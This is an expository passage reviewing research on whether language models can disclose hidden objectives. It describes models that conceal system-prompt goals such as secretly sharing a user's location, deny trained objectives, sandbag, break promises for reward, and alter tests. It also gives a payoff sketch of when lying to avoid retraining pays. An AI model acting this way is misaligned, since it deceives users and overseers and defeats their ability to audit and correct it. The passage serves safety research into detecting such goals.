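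*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can safely assume an animal has drives such as hunger, and can then infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. If a model only produces text, its statements are also its actions, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no separate behaviour to show which statement reflects what it believes. Researchers therefore have to explain a model's report of its goals as they would any of its other behaviour.

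### Getting models to admit a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model that had learned to admit simple mistakes would also admit a hidden objective. They made 770 short conversations from 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In each conversation, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these conversations, so it learned to make some mistakes and to admit them.

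They then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt, which the user does not see. In one task, the model booked travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The system prompt also included an instruction to keep the objective strictly confidential. For each of four tasks, the researchers made 20 transcripts with a hidden objective and 20 without, and questioned the model ten times about each.

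They measured detection with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to having, and precision is the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of control cases.

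Li and colleagues also divided each objective into three details, and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of the ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original model. In a harder version, the system prompt also supplied an innocent objective for the model to report instead. This made no difference to the fine-tuned model's results on three of the four tasks.

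One weakness of Perez and Long's proposal is that a model might learn to give whatever answer the researchers believe. A further experiment by Li and colleagues bears on this. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, so that its beliefs differed from the truth. When they trained it to call its wrong answers false, it later mostly failed to admit hidden objectives. When they trained it to call those answers true, as it believed, most of the effect returned. The training seems to have helped by teaching the model to report its own belief, whether or not it was correct.

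However, the model could find these objectives without introspection, because they were written in its prompt. Li and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer questions about transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1. It detected hidden objectives only slightly less well, so reading the text was mostly enough, although it revealed fewer details and the decoys now worked. The experiment tests whether a model will disclose an objective it can easily state, not whether it can discover one that training has given it.

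Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when the user gave conflicting instructions (61% of the time, down from 72%). Because the order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, some of the admissions may reflect disobedience more than honesty. Li and colleagues think disobedience probably contributed but was not the main cause.

### Reporting the habits but not the goal

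A harder test uses an objective the model learned in training. Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users would not want this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. The replication has 52 known habits that exploit the biases of reward models, and its training discouraged it from disclosing these habits.

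Shenoy and colleagues attached their introspection adapter, the added weights that make a model describe what it has learned, and asked the model 100 general questions. It reported 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. The model had acquired one of the 16 by generalising from the others, without direct training. But it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the reason for all the habits.

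The adapter was trained on models that each had a single behaviour to report, so it wasn't trained to describe a goal that leads to dozens of behaviours. An auditor might guess the goal from the list, but the list would also fit a model that had learned 52 unrelated habits. To test for a shared goal, the auditor could tell the model about a new bias in reward models and check whether the model exploits that bias. Anthropic's original model did, which would be unexpected if its habits were unrelated.

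Asking a model directly about its goals can produce misleading answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the open replication and the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about 20 yes-or-no questions. When asked whether it had an objective to exhibit whatever behaviours it believed reward models rate highly, the ordinary model said yes, while the model trained to do this said no. The trained model also said it had a hidden objective, denied having a secret objective, and claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. However, it correctly predicted that it would exploit a new reward-model bias if told about one.

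Llama may be an especially poor choice for research on self-reports. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four behaviours, such as inventing citations, that none had been trained to have. Llama falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. Many experiments on hidden objectives use Llama 3.3 70B, so their results may underestimate what newer models can report.

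### How much a report should change an auditor's mind

A report is evidence for a goal only if systems with the goal give that report more often than systems without it. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Ten other methods had failed to detect these models reliably. The two models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, while comparable models that did not sandbag reported it in 15.8%.

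Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model sandbags. If S means that it does and R means that one response reports it, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | R) = P(R | S) P(S) / [P(R | S) P(S) + P(R | not S) P(not S)]

= (0.330 × 0.05) / (0.330 × 0.05 + 0.158 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10.

One report therefore raises the probability from 5% to about 10%. One response that does not report sandbagging lowers it to about 4%:

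(0.670 × 0.05) / (0.670 × 0.05 + 0.842 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04.

Ten answers from the same model all come from the same weights and the same adapter, so whatever caused one false report is likely to cause others. If all ten reported sandbagging, applying the rule after each answer would raise the probability to about 99%, but that calculation assumes that the answers are independent.

The 15.8% figure is an average that very different groups of models could produce. If every harmless model reported sandbagging in about 16% of its responses, ten reports in a row from one of them would be extremely unlikely. Alternatively, 16% of harmless models might always report it while the others never do. If sandbaggers were split the same way, with a third always reporting it, the second to tenth reports would add no information, and the probability would stay at 10%. The truth probably lies between these extremes.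 To find out where, researchers need to know how much the rate varies between models, which they can't learn from only two sandbaggers.

Asking different questions helps somewhat. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a second model reads the first model's answers to many questions and guesses whether it has a hidden behaviour. According to the second model's instructions, a model without a hidden behaviour still invents a "goal" under the study's system prompt. Invented goals are usually generic and differ from answer to answer, whereas a model with a real hidden behaviour tends to name the same one repeatedly. But consistent answers don't prove that the reported behaviour is real. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that an introspection adapter could make a model incorrectly report the same kind of behaviour almost every time.

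### Goals that a model cannot report

Some goals may have no internal representation that a model can put into words. CoinRun's agent could run to the right without representing "the end of the level" as a goal. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on the J-space, Claude tracked line lengths without being able to report the number. Cooney and colleagues think researchers could probably train a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest.

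The most dangerous goals may also be easier to find, because a system may need to be aware of its goal in most conversations to carry out a complicated plan across many of them without being caught. This argument is plausible for long-term plots, but it is less reassuring about a system that does harm through a simple habit, such as always choosing the action that makes its work look finished.

Kutsyk and Zieliński distinguish methods that get a model to disclose something it knows from methods that get it to describe a behaviour it may not know about. A developer who sees only the model's denial can't tell which kind of method is needed.

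Post-training makes reassuring answers especially uninformative. Developers train assistants to say that they want to be helpful and avoid harm, so models with and without a hidden goal will both give that answer. If both give it 99% of the time, the answer does not change the probability that a model has a hidden goal.

Researchers have also validated most of these methods only on goals they added deliberately. Fine-tuning creates a difference between the altered model and the original, and an introspection adapter may learn to describe that difference. A goal that arose during a model's main training would already be in the original, so there would be no version without the goal to compare it with.

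Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours: giving uncritical praise to people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers, and writing code that produced the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The model reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when the researchers added it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when it was already in the original model throughout that training. Without an adapter the rate was zero, so some of the ability did carry over. But an original model with an adapter also reports many behaviours it doesn't have, and an auditor would have to pick out the true reports.

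A model may also state its goal correctly and still be wrong about what it will do. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly predicted that an instruction to use variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_` would not make it write loops, but it wrote loops in all five samples.

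Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy can be misleading here. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. They therefore measure how much better a model does than a simple rule like this. The same correction matters for self-reports about goals. A model that behaves well in 999 of 1,000 situations can be 99.9% accurate by predicting that it always behaves well, but it would miss the one situation where it behaves badly, which is the one a developer needs to know about.

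### When disclosure has a cost

A system that could report its goal might have a reason not to. If developers retrain any model that admits to an unwanted goal, a model pursuing such a goal will serve it better by denying it, as long as the developers are likely to believe the denial.

Suppose keeping its goal secret is worth 10 to a system, and what it could still achieve after disclosure is worth 2. If developers catch half of all false denials and a system that is caught gets nothing, a denial is worth 5 on average, so the system does better by lying. Disclosure is the better choice only if developers catch more than 80% of false denials. If they also offered a reward worth 4 for disclosure, disclosing would be worth 6, and they would need to catch just over 40% of false denials.

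*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that some unintended goals may take little to satisfy, and that satisfying them would make an AI more willing to reveal them. This could work for a system that wants a high score on its current task, but it would not work for one that wants something developers can't safely provide. The second system would also have the most reason to pretend that its wants were modest.

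The other option is to get better at catching false denials. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 13 versions of two Qwen models they had trained to conceal something. In one example, the model believed the user was female. It used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. In its written reasoning, the model stated its belief and then decided to deny it, which showed that it was lying.

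Three of the detectors used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers. When a prompt had told models to lie, these detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. On the models trained to conceal something, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They may still be useful alongside other evidence.

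### Testing a goal without asking about it

Developers who use reinforcement learning have a specific unintended goal to look for. An automated grader scores the model's outputs during training, and the model could learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, just as going for the coin and going to the end of the level did.

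Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. Asking a model about it is unlikely to reveal it, because the model may treat the person asking as another grader. In one transcript they picked as an illustration, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They therefore changed what the models believed and observed how their behaviour changed. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers about what the grader and other authorities preferred. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the models could not simply copy an example. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred some feature f and the developers preferred its opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

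gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the feature appears in the model's output, G is the grader and D is the developers. Suppose the feature is a compact way of building lists in Python. If a model used it 90% of the time when it believed the grader preferred it and 20% of the time when it believed the developers did, the gap would be 70 points in the grader's favour.

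The method has to describe the two authorities as wanting different things. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues described the preferences of only one authority, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model trying to please its developers would then have looked like one trying to please the grader.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

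| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. A developer who tested only that version would have missed how heavily the model's honesty depended on what it believed would be rewarded. In a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, this belief also made a much larger difference to the late version than to the early one. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its preferences between the other authorities changed little.

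Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose tendencies they already partly knew. Redwood Research had trained two models that cheated on coding tasks by altering the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. Højmark's team also trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right authority, but on three of the four tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

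The method has important limits. It was tested on one training run and mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. So if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would not know whether the model had none or the documents had failed. A more capable model might also notice that its beliefs had been altered.

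Even a large gap does not fully identify the goal. A model might want reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward to avoid being retrained, so that it can protect something else it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To tell these motivations apart, researchers would need new situations in which they lead to different actions, as with CoinRun.

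These results also make it somewhat less clear which confessions are false. Cooney and colleagues counted the ordinary Llama's claim to pursue high scores from reward models as false because nobody had deliberately given it that objective, but training can apparently produce a similar objective unintentionally. Llama also made other false confessions, so a general tendency to say yes is the more likely explanation for its claim, but only a test of its behaviour could settle this.

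### Using reports to decide what to test

Tests like these require a hypothesis. To compare four authorities on three style choices, Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune 36 models for each saved version of o3. Nobody could do this for every goal a system might have. Asking a model about itself takes a few seconds, and its answers can suggest which hypotheses to test.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, 50 of which sandbag, and takes one response from each. Going by the sandbagging figures, about 17 of the sandbaggers and 150 of the other models would report sandbagging. The developer could then run expensive tests on just those 167 models. About 1 in 10 of them would be sandbaggers, compared with 1 in 20 in a random sample, but the other 33 sandbaggers would go untested. Reports with this accuracy can help a developer decide which models to test first, but they can't show that a model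 doesn't sandbag.

Self-reports are most useful when they are specific enough to suggest a test. If a model reports that it praises Anthropic researchers uncritically, an auditor can send it the same essay twice, mentioning in only one version that the writer works at Anthropic, and compare the feedback. A general report, such as that the model wants to be helpful, doesn't suggest a test like this.

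Inspecting the network can add a different kind of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the J-space of a model trained to exploit reward models. These words are close to the objective that Shenoy and colleagues' adapter left out. If suppressing such a representation stopped the model from exploiting biases, an auditor would have good reason to think the representation was part of the goal and not just an associated idea.

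When a model admits to something specific that its training discouraged it from disclosing, the admission is worth investigating, even if such admissions are often false. A denial is weak evidence that a system lacks a goal if the system might be unaware of the goal or have a reason to hide it.

### Would better introspection make systems more honest or more deceptive?

Lindsey suggests that introspection could make models more transparent but also, more speculatively, help them deceive or scheme. A system that knew its own goal could plan around it, and might recognise which of its habits would reveal it. If the system could also control its internal states, it might be able to hide the goal from people inspecting its activations. Training that makes a model aware of an unwanted goal it was pursuing unknowingly could therefore lead it to pursue that goal deliberately.

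Models can already deceive people without being good at introspection. GPT-4.1 concealed the objectives in its prompt in every test, and the late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed the grader would reward this. Neither model needed to examine its own activations to do so. But a model does need some access to what it has learned to report accurately on goals it acquired in training. Keeping models bad at introspection would prevent such reports but still leave them many ways to deceive.

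The main danger is improving a model's self-knowledge without improving its honesty, which is separate. Li and colleagues made a model much more likely to disclose objectives it could already state, while introspection adapters help models describe habits they otherwise don't report. Keeping the reporting ability in an adapter that developers attach only during an audit would limit the risk, but a capable model could still develop self-knowledge through ordinary training. Developers would need to test whether a model that gets better at describing its habits also gets better at hiding them.
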